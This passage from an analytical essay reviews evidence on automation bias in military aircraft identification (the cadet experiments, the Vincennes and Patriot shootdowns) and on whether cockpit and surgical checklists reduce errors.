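Military experiments are much scarcer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds under time pressure, with some of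 these features partly or fully hidden.

In each round, participants gave a first answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either having completed extensive testing and training or still undergoing it. The recommendation was correct or incorrect at random.

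Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to come closest to using it well. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. The results broadly followed this pattern. People with the least background in AI were slightly more averse to it, while over-reliance appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the description of the adviser's training also affected the results.

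The background score measured knowledge of AI only loosely. It combined experience of using AI, familiarity with it, and two quiz questions, which counted for a fifth of the total. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions correctly. The upper end of the curve therefore mostly describes people who had read about AI and used it a good deal, and gives little evidence about people who understood how such systems fail.

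Horowitz and Kahn also argued that the general public was a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ. Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption in May 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

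Kahn and colleagues counted only the easier rounds with AI advice. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of those rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. Both figures are shares of all those rounds, including the ones in which the advice was right. They also calculated adjusted rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians. These are about twice as high mainly because they cover only the rounds with wrong advice, which made up about half of the total.

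| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Wrong advice followed | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Approximate rounds with wrong advice | 796 | 258 |
| Share of wrong-advice rounds | 18.0% | 7.8% |
| Adjusted rate | 18.2% | 8.3% |

Adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI barely changes the figures. The uncertainty is larger, with the true rate plausibly between 4.4% and 12.1% for cadets and between 15.0% and 21.3% for civilians. These ranges do not overlap, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the cadets' figure is based on 20 mistakes.

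The evidence for the paper's other main result is much weaker. It reports that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and concludes that the cadets were no less averse to algorithms. But only about half of the rounds contained right advice, so the civilians' 718 rejections, taken literally, would mean that they refused nine in every ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes everyone who kept their first answer, even those whose answer was already correct.

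The cadets were right 77% of the time in the practice rounds. If their first answers in the counted rounds were equally good, then as a rough estimate they were already right in about 199 of the 258 rounds with right advice. A cadet could have rejected the advice in the other 59 or so, and did in about 30. Half is still a high rate of rejection, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether it is higher or lower than the civilians' rate. They also can't support the paper's claim that people in both groups were readier to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice.

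These rejections are also hard to call aversion because chance decided whether each recommendation was right. The choice had two options and the aid was correct about half of the time, so it was no better than a coin toss, and a participant who ignored it completely would have lost nothing on average. The participants had no way to know this, so the experiment does measure how easily a recommendation swayed them, but it is a poor test of whether they trusted a good aid as much as they should.

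### Skill, training and the missing stakes

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets may have resisted wrong advice because of their education at West Point, which includes teaching on AI and on decisions in war, but say they cannot prove this. The cadets changed their answers more often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% of cases) than when the adviser was described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Relying more on the "tested" adviser was a sensible use of the information they had, even though in this experiment it was no more accurate than the other.

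A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They scored 77% in practice and the civilians scored 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has no strong reason to keep an answer when an adviser disagrees. The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. But a score from five rounds is a crude measure of skill, since a person who guessed every time would have an even chance of scoring 60% or more. The adjustment may therefore have removed only part of the difference in skill.

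Skill could also have the opposite effect. Only someone whose first answer was right can switch to a wrong one, so the cadets probably had more opportunities to be misled than the civilians did. They were still misled less often, which makes the result more impressive unless their skill and confidence explain it.

There is little evidence that training explains the cadets' results. Cadets scored much higher than civilians on the background index (0.41 against 0.25), and 14% of them answered both quiz questions correctly. In the combined sample, however, background in AI did not predict whether people followed wrong advice. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets, though a simple statistical adjustment could miss a curved relationship like the one Horowitz and Kahn found. The groups also differed in many other ways. The cadets were American and 72%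 male, while the civilians came from nine countries and were 43% male. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director invited completed the survey. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to compare cadets who had received it with similar cadets who had not.

The three-year gap between the surveys adds another uncertainty. Civilians answered in 2022 and cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had changed little. The first point is right, but the experiment also depends on what people think when they read that advice comes from an AI, and three years of using chatbots could have made them more trusting or more wary. Running the civilian survey again in 2025 would have shown whether the gap affected the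 results.

The experiment left out omission errors, so it could not test whether people were less careful when an aid gave no alert. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, missed events rose from 3% to 41% when the aid gave no alert. A cadet who is good at rejecting a wrong label may be no better than anyone else at noticing an aircraft that the aid has not flagged.

Finally, the survey had no real stakes. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on it and earned a small course credit for finishing, whether or not their answers were accurate. Real stakes might make officers check more carefully, but they might also lead officers to reject good advice, since Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people grew more cautious about algorithms as decisions became more serious. A low rate of over-trust in a classroom exercise can't show which would happen in an operations room.

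### Language models and serving officers

Most of this research used aids that gave an alert, a label or a number. A language model can produce a fluent paragraph with reasons, and readers may take the fluency as a sign of accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, another 2026 paper, cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias while using an advanced language model, even when the model was wrong. The trial extends the older finding to language models but does not show that they mislead people more than alerts do, which would require giving the same wrong advice in both forms.

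For a staff officer, the form of the advice could matter a good deal. A written target summary that explains why a building is a command post gives the officer reasoning to evaluate, and evaluating it can feel like checking the facts. If the explanation and the conclusion come from the same outdated record, the officer has confirmed only that the summary is internally consistent.

There is even less evidence from serving officers. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but its participants were students. In 2025, Paul Lushenko published a conjoint experiment with members of the US military. In a conjoint experiment, people judge imaginary options whose features vary at random, which lets the researcher estimate how much each feature matters to them. According to Kahn and colleagues, this experiment and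 Lushenko's earlier work with cadets found that military participants trusted AI in principle but were conservative about how to use and oversee it.

The West Point cadets fit that description. They were more likely than the civilians both to see many benefits in AI and to call it dangerous. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed. Such attitudes are encouraging, but the pilots in Mosier's simulator shut down the engine despite having sound views about when to trust a fire warning.

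## Air defence: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot in 2003

Crews of two American air-defence systems have faced in combat the kind of choice that students and cadets made on a screen. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing about 290 people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition jets, killing three airmen. In their 2024 study, Kahn and colleagues present the cases as near opposites, in which the Army trusted its machine too much and the Navy crew disregarded one that was right. That description mostly fits the Patriot cases but fits the Vincennes poorly.

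### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, and headed towards the ship. The flight had left from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airlines and the Iranian military. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. Aegis recorded its data on tape, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators could compare the data with what the crew said. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes the sequence of events.

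| Time (GMT) | What the system held | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending a civilian code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code only | A supervisor announces a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that an F-14 is approaching; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
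| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude begin; Rogers decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship launches two missiles |

The airliner climbed steadily until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. It stayed inside its air corridor and sent the same civilian code throughout.

The misidentification of the airliner as an F-14 began with a radio reply. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a query to an aircraft, and a transponder on board answers with a code. Only military aircraft send Mode II codes, while any aircraft can send Mode III. The ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. But the supervisor had left the equipment listening for replies from the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and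 it did not automatically follow the airliner as it moved. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the code could have come from a military aircraft parked at the airfield.

Aegis's main computers, which match each reply to a particular aircraft, never recorded a military code for Flight 655. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed aircraft data to the ship's commanders, queried the airliner again and got only a Mode III reply. Both the coordinator and the supervisor still became convinced that it was an F-14. This part of the disaster looks like automation bias, because they relied on a single reading that other equipment contradicted.

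The second error concerned altitude. The four large screens the commanders watched showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude, which someone had to read from a small text display on a console. When the airliner was about 15 miles away, the coordinator began calling out that it was descending, and was reportedly yelling by the end. The coordinator's own display would have shown it climbing.

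Fogarty's team never fully explained this. The coordinator may have called out falling ranges that others heard as altitudes, or may have mixed up the two numbers. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an event unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. Some of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The tapes show the aircraft at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea, so the crew had probably mixed a later reading into their memory of the approach. A later reading can't explain warnings the coordinator gave before the launch.

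Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) describes another possibility, based on a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Dotterway. Aegis first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then automatically switched to 4131, the number the nearby frigate USS Sides had given it. The old number passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman, so anyone who asked for 4474 would have received the wrong aircraft's data. Fogarty's team ruled out a fault in which two aircraft shared the number 4131. However, their timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it had been about 383. This may be a coincidence, and one look at an aircraft at 11,900 feet would not by itself explain reports of a dive.

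The captain's air-warfare adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him. He told the investigators that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. He was also relaying reports to headquarters by radio, and the officer who might have checked the coordinator was inexperienced. Rogers, the captain, was mostly watching the gunboats. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

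Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and this one had ignored every warning. Crowe probably gave altitude too little weight, since Fogarty's team considered it one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. The airliner's silence was also weak evidence of hostility, because its pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

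The base rate also favoured an airliner. Bandar Abbas had ten civilian departures scheduled that day, while the investigators listed about one F-14 flight a day from there over the previous week. The gun battle in progress made an attack more likely than usual, but that was a reason to check the console more carefully. Aboard the Sides, about 18 miles away, two of the crew thought the aircraft was civilian and the captain judged that it was not a threat. They had similar data, but they were not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for them.

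Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as a case of bias against automation, and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe instead said that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and left that judgement to people. Aegis supplied an altitude and a code but gave no advice for the crew to reject, so "algorithm aversion" is the wrong name for what happened. The crew trusted one misleading instrument and then each other. Their mistakes reached the public, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out. Crowe first said the airliner was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor.

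### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The US Army sent its Patriots to Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Both shootdowns began when the system misclassified a friendly jet as a missile.

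Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's radar screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading directly for the battery. The battery's crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight groups of contributing factors, most of which were in place before the Tornado appeared on the screen.

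One factor in the Patriot's 2003 shootdown of a British Tornado was the system's rule for classifying anti-radiation missiles. The rule was very broad because it was based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado fitted it when starting its descent. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

IFF should have saved the Tornado. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but it did not have the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault, probably a power failure. The crew had checked their switches and the cockpit gave no warning, so they had no reason to follow the procedure for flying without IFF. If the fault disabled every mode, the battery's missing Mode 1 codes made no difference on this flight.

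The Patriot's software also counted a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the symbol on the operators' screen already depended partly on it. The operators may have taken the missing reply as independent confirmation of that symbol.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have let them identify the Tornado. They had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had included little on recognising false alarms.

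On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that avoiding Patriots had been one of White's top concerns in his last e-mail home. Operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says the command centre believed it had to respond quickly and ordered the threatened battery to launch status.

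The reports from the two batteries may have shared a cause, so their agreement may not be strong confirmation. Ding explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" with the path of a ballistic missile. If that happened with White's jet, the second radar helped to create the error that it seemed to confirm. The military's published summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet.

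In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic faults in the newly upgraded Patriot had contributed. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes Riggs's account of false tracks on Patriot screens, where some were friendly aircraft and others corresponded to nothing. A representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into one command post shouting "Don't shoot!" while the operators stared at their screens.

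The Defense Science Board described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic. But Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had to decide whether to fire, though they had only a minute to do so. The human approval step did not prevent these commission errors.

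### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 30-day campaign, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for each missile. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the system recognised all nine missiles but misclassified one sortie in a thousand:

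- False missile tracks: 41,000 ÷ 1,000 = 41
- All "missile" labels: 41 + 9 = 50
- Chance that a label is right: 9 ÷ 50 = 18%

The system would classify 99.9% of friendly flights correctly, yet more than four-fifths of its missile warnings would be false. Its warnings would be reliable only if the error rate were far lower.

| Assumed share of sorties misclassified | False missile tracks | Real missiles | Chance that a label is right |
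|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 41,000 | 1 | 9 | 90% |

Patriots fired on two friendly aircraft, or about one in every 20,000 sorties, but that made two of their 11 engagements mistakes. Ding counts three of 12 by including an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the F-16's pilot fired on the battery. The system must have misclassified aircraft more often than it shot them down, since crews also saw false tracks that did not end in a launch.

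The number of real missiles is uncertain too. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot crews held fire on another six missiles because of where they were going to land. Counting all 15 raises the illustrative figure from 18% to about 27%. A single sortie could also pass several of the 60 or so Patriot units, so the Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, enough that even a very rare error was likely to happen somewhere.

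The Patriot's "anti-radiation missile" label for the Tornado was even less likely to be correct. All nine missiles that the Patriots engaged were ballistic, so those engagements didn't make the label more believable.

A label that is right 18% of the time is still worth acting on in some way, because ignoring all 50 warnings would let nine missiles through. The crew needs another piece of evidence. If a working IFF check cleared 95% of the misclassified aircraft, about two false tracks would remain alongside the nine missiles, and about 81% of the remaining labels would be right. This assumes that the check does not fail for the same reason as the classification, an assumption that did not hold for the Tornado.

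### Army and Navy habits of control

Patriot and Aegis offer a similar range of modes, from manual identification to automatic firing. But Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and the Navy taught their crews to treat the systems very differently.

| | Army (Patriot) | Navy (Aegis) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 makes automatic engagement the default | Prefers decisions by the crew |
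| Identification | The system can classify tracks automatically | Several sailors take part, and can identify tracks by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Rote drills, according to critics | Warns that parts of the system, such as IFF, may fail |
| Main habit | Trust the system and fire early | Trust the watch team |

The Army had reasons for its approach. Crews have little time to discuss an incoming ballistic missile, and the Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged them to trust it. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design. That design was poorly suited to Iraq in 2003, where there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

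The evidence about the Navy is thinner. Kahn and colleagues rely partly on a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it can't show what that crew had learned. Under the manual, sailors who are short of time and can't get the correct IFF response must assume the aircraft is an enemy. A crew that followed this rule could have shot down the Tornado as well.

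Armed forces can run similar machines in very different ways, but this comparison does not show which way is safer, because it covers only a few disasters, 15 years apart, involving different threats. The Navy's preference for human judgement did not prevent the Vincennes disaster, because the people whose judgement mattered most were listening to one another instead of checking their displays.

### Designers, complexity and crews

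Ding argues that explanations like this start too late, because designers and buyers had made the most important decisions years earlier. The armed forces usually bought software through a "waterfall" process. Officials and contractors fixed the requirements first, then moved through design, development and testing. Operators tried the system only near the end, when fundamental changes had become slow and expensive. Ding finds that the same separation between contractors and users contributed to the Patriot's failure to stop a missile at Dhahran in 1991.

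His best evidence from Aegis concerns the altitude display. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War, pushed for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Aegis went to sea without it, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings themselves during combat. Jaffe recalls that the Navy's review of the software requirements involved one meeting of a few hours. Government auditors later found that crews in trials could predict the direction, timing and type of the mock attacks.

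After the shootdown, Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, much as Jaffe had wanted. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

The Patriot evidence is even stronger, because people knew about the faults before the war. IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. Testers had also found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army did not correct this fault or cover it in operators' training.

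Ding tests this account against two older theories. Normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody foresees, and in a tightly coupled one, a small fault spreads before anyone can stop it. The theory fits the ghost tracks and, if Dotterway is right, the reassigned track number. It explains the Patriot's IFF problems much less well, because they were neither new nor surprising.

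High reliability theory holds that some organisations can run dangerous technology safely for long periods by training hard, learning from failures and deferring to experienced people close to the problem. This helps to explain why disaster was more likely with an inexperienced officer on the Vincennes and with Patriot crews who had little practice at spotting false alarms. But as Ding points out, better operators could not have redesigned the software. Deference can also go wrong, as it did when the Vincennes's commanders deferred to a confident petty officer who was close to the data but mistaken.

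Ding's theory explains why the crews had poor tools, but not why these crews failed. The consoles showed the airliner's correct altitude, though awkwardly, and the Vincennes's adviser did not read it. The Tornado's faulty transponder and the battery's missing communications equipment were also problems outside the Patriot's software. Because the waterfall process was typical of military software, it often produced systems that worked well too, and three accidents can't show how much it raised the risk. Ding's contrasting case is the Air Force planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, which developers improved with regular feedback from users, but that software scheduled flights and never had to distinguish an airliner from a fighter.

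These explanations lead to different remedies. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, given how little time and information they had. The Tornado shootdown suggests that he is too pessimistic, since the system would probably have corrected itself if the Patriot crew had waited. But their training discouraged waiting, which could have killed them if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

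## What checklists do and the evidence that they work

The air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes had the airliner's correct altitude on a console and did not read it. A checklist should prevent that kind of lapse by prompting a specific person to check specific information at the right moment. Checklists are best known from aviation, but the best evidence on whether they save lives comes from surgery.

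### The crash of the Model 299

On 30 October 1935, Boeing's Model 299, a prototype four-engine bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio during a US Army Air Corps competition. It climbed too steeply, stalled at about 300 feet, fell onto a field and burned. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013), the pilot, Major Ployer Hill, was an experienced test pilot flying the type for the first time. Hill and Boeing's test pilot, Leslie Tower, died of their injuries.

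*Model 299 Crash*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, reports that the Army's investigators blamed the elevator lock. The elevator is the hinged surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose, and locking it stops the wind from damaging a parked aircraft. On earlier types the lock was a piece of wood with a red streamer, which anyone walking past could see. The Model 299 had internal locks that the pilot released from the cockpit. "Neither Hill nor I had unlocked the controls," the surviving co-pilot recalled in an account published by the Air Force Historical Foundation. The investigators also considered it possible that Hill had pressed the release handle only partway or that the mechanism had failed. They thought a pilot was unlikely to notice the problem until it was too late.

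The Air Corps responded with written checklists for use at take-off, in flight, and before and after landing. MOAA's *Model 299*, an article from an association of US military officers, credits the investigators with this idea, but their findings do not mention a checklist. The idea was not new. In 1911 Benjamin Foulois, a US Army officer, wrote a rule that the pilot and the mechanic must each inspect an aircraft independently before flight. A British squadron had something close to a modern cockpit list by 1918. After 1935, though, crews increasingly had a list in the cockpit instead of learning the steps by heart.

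Air & Space Forces Magazine says the crash has "almost unquestionably" saved thousands of lives since, but nobody can confirm that number because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. It is easier to see how a checklist would have saved Hill, because the danger was known, the crew had time to look for it on the ground, and the right action was the same before every flight.

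The wording would have mattered, though. An instruction to release the lock would have reminded a pilot who forgot it, but a pilot who pressed the handle only halfway would still have answered "done". An instruction to move the controls through their full range would have exposed all three faults that the investigators considered, because following it tests whether the controls work.

### What a cockpit checklist does

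Airlines used checklists for decades before anyone studied them closely. In the late 1980s, US investigators named misuse of a checklist as a probable cause of three major airline accidents within 25 months. Degani and Wiener, in *Cockpit Checklists* (1993), searched for research on checklist design and found none. They watched 42 crews of one American airline on 72 flights, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read reports of accidents and near misses. They concentrated on routine checklists.

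A cockpit checklist makes up for lapses of memory when a crew is tired or distracted. It also sets a common order of work, divides the tasks between the pilots and lets each monitor the other. Because every crew follows the same list, two pilots who have never met can work together, and managers and regulators have a standard to hold crews to.

Crews run a checklist in one of two ways. With a do-list, a pilot reads an item, carries it out and moves to the next. With challenge and response, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory, then one reads out each item while the other checks it and replies. Most commercial airlines use challenge and response. A do-list requires less memory, but if an interruption makes the pilot skip a line, no later step reveals the omission.

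To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a pilot forgets to set the flaps, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed, once in 100 flights. If the pilot misses the mistake on the second pass one time in 20, the aircraft takes off without flaps once in 2,000 flights. If the other pilot also looks and is equally likely to miss it, that falls to once in 40,000. These figures hold only if the checks are independent. A pilot who hears "flaps" and answers from a memory of setting them, without looking, will repeat the original mistake. If the other pilot does not look either, the risk returns to one in 100.

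### How crews get checklists wrong

Degani and Wiener saw that happen on ordinary flights. Some pilots replied as soon as they heard the item, without looking at the control. In some cockpits, the pilot reading the list never looked up to check the reply. At night, a few crews took the card from its slot but did not turn on a light to read it. Others just touched the card and recited the list from memory.

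In 1988, Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed just after leaving Dallas-Fort Worth because the crew had not extended the flaps. On the cockpit recording, one officer called "flaps" and another gave the correct response, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", less than a second later, too quickly to have checked the handle, the dial and the light. The pilot who answered may not have been careless in the usual sense, since many pilots told Degani and Wiener that they had at some point looked at a wrong setting and seen the right one. The pilots in Mosier's simulator who remembered signs of fire that never appeared may have made a similar mistake.

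Interruptions cause a different kind of failure. In 1983, the first officer of a Republic Airlines MD-82 was running the climb checklist alone, as the airline's procedure required. They planned to pause partway through, but then had to retract the flaps and change radio frequency, and probably never switched on the pumps for the centre fuel tank. Both engines stopped at 35,000 feet, although that tank still held plenty of fuel. The crew restarted them at 12,000 feet.

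A checklist can also lead to interruptions when its order doesn't match the order of the work. One crew in Denver reached the fuel item before the fuel had arrived, carried on with the list and remembered the item about ten minutes after take-off. The crew estimated in their report that fuel arrived after the preflight checklist in about three-quarters of the airline's departures there. Crews therefore had to put off the item on most departures, and a paper card gives no reminder to go back to it.

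Cutting a checklist to the items that are most dangerous to miss makes crews more likely to run it properly, but then nobody checks the items removed. Long lists have their own problems. One aircraft type had 76 items to check before starting the engines, and pilots complained that they accidentally skipped lines in long lists. They also called out several items at once to save time, or turned the check into a do-list. Degani and Wiener favoured dividing long lists into shorter ones and putting the most critical items first, before an interruption becomes likely. They would repeat only a few items, which pilots call "killer items" because missing any one of them could cause a crash.

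Pressure to leave on time makes all of these failures more likely. In one report, a captain began the take-off instead of waiting 30 seconds for the flight engineer to finish the list. The engineer finished it when the aircraft was 10 knots below the speed at which the crew must decide whether to continue.

Airlines also disagreed about whether to drop items that a computer already monitored. Boeing left such items off its list for the 757, reasoning that the aircraft would alert the crew. Some airlines put them back. They had good reason to. On the Delta flight, and on a Northwest Airlines flight that crashed at Detroit in 1987, a system that should have warned of the wrong take-off settings gave no warning. If the item is removed, the crew has only the computer to alert them, and omission errors happen when it fails to do so.

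Degani and Wiener did not set out to produce statistics, so their study can't show how often crews make these mistakes or how many accidents checklists prevent. Aviation adopted the checklist because the idea was sensible, but when surgeons adopted it much later, they measured patient deaths.

### Two results from surgery

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are facts, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Others are actions, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before the first cut. Several prompt conversations, in which staff introduce themselves and the surgeon describes the steps most likely to go wrong.

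Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. Trained staff first recorded deaths and major complications among patients aged 16 or over having non-cardiac surgery. Each hospital then introduced the checklist over one week to one month, and the same staff recorded these outcomes for later patients in the same operating rooms. They followed each patient until discharge or for 30 days, whichever came first. The study had no comparison hospitals that went without the checklist.

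Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, that adopted checklists under a government policy. They used administrative health records to compare the three months before adoption with the three months after.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or procedures after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
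| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The falls in deaths and complications were both statistically significant in the eight hospitals, but neither was in Ontario. The Ontario results don't rule out an effect on deaths, since they are compatible with anything from a fall of about 20% in the odds of death to a rise of 3%. The measured difference, if real, would mean about 60 deaths avoided in three months. The evidence against the checklist is stronger for complications, where the Ontario results are compatible with a fall of at most about 10%, compared with the 36% found in the eight hospitals.

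### Why the results differ

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less to gain. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, describes a concern that checklists achieve little where care is already good. The eight-hospital study partly fits this. Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in its four hospitals in poorer countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% in its four in rich countries, where the drop could have been chance. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, likewise found fewer complications in poorer settings but no clear benefit in developed countries. But good care at the start can't be the whole explanation, because complications also fell in the eight-hospital study's four rich-country hospitals, from 10.3% to 7.1%, and one of those hospitals was in Toronto, Ontario's capital.

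The way hospitals introduced the list probably matters more. Haynes and colleagues required every hospital to have a local leader and the support of management. They told each leader where the hospital's care had fallen short and helped to train the staff. Three hospitals also began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common. A government policy can make hospitals adopt a form without any of these measures.

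A hospital may also report that it uses the list when its teams carry out only part of it. Periop Leader (2025), a trade publication, described a study in which teams introduced themselves and discussed the case almost every time, but 29% of patients did not get antibiotics on time, and teams did not display essential images in more than half of procedures. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes*, a 2022 review, noted that little research describes how teams actually complete the list.

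The original study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so some of the improvement could have come from other changes, or from staff taking more care because they knew about the study. Haynes and colleagues replied that the study took less than a year, too short for care to improve so much by itself, and that having an observer in the room made no difference to the result. The second reply is weak, because teams without an observer still knew that someone was counting their complications.

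Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps at each hospital, including giving antibiotics, counting sponges and confirming the patient's identity.

| Hospital | Patients who got all six steps, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% and 94.2% | 11.6% and 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% and 55.3% | 7.8% and 6.3% |
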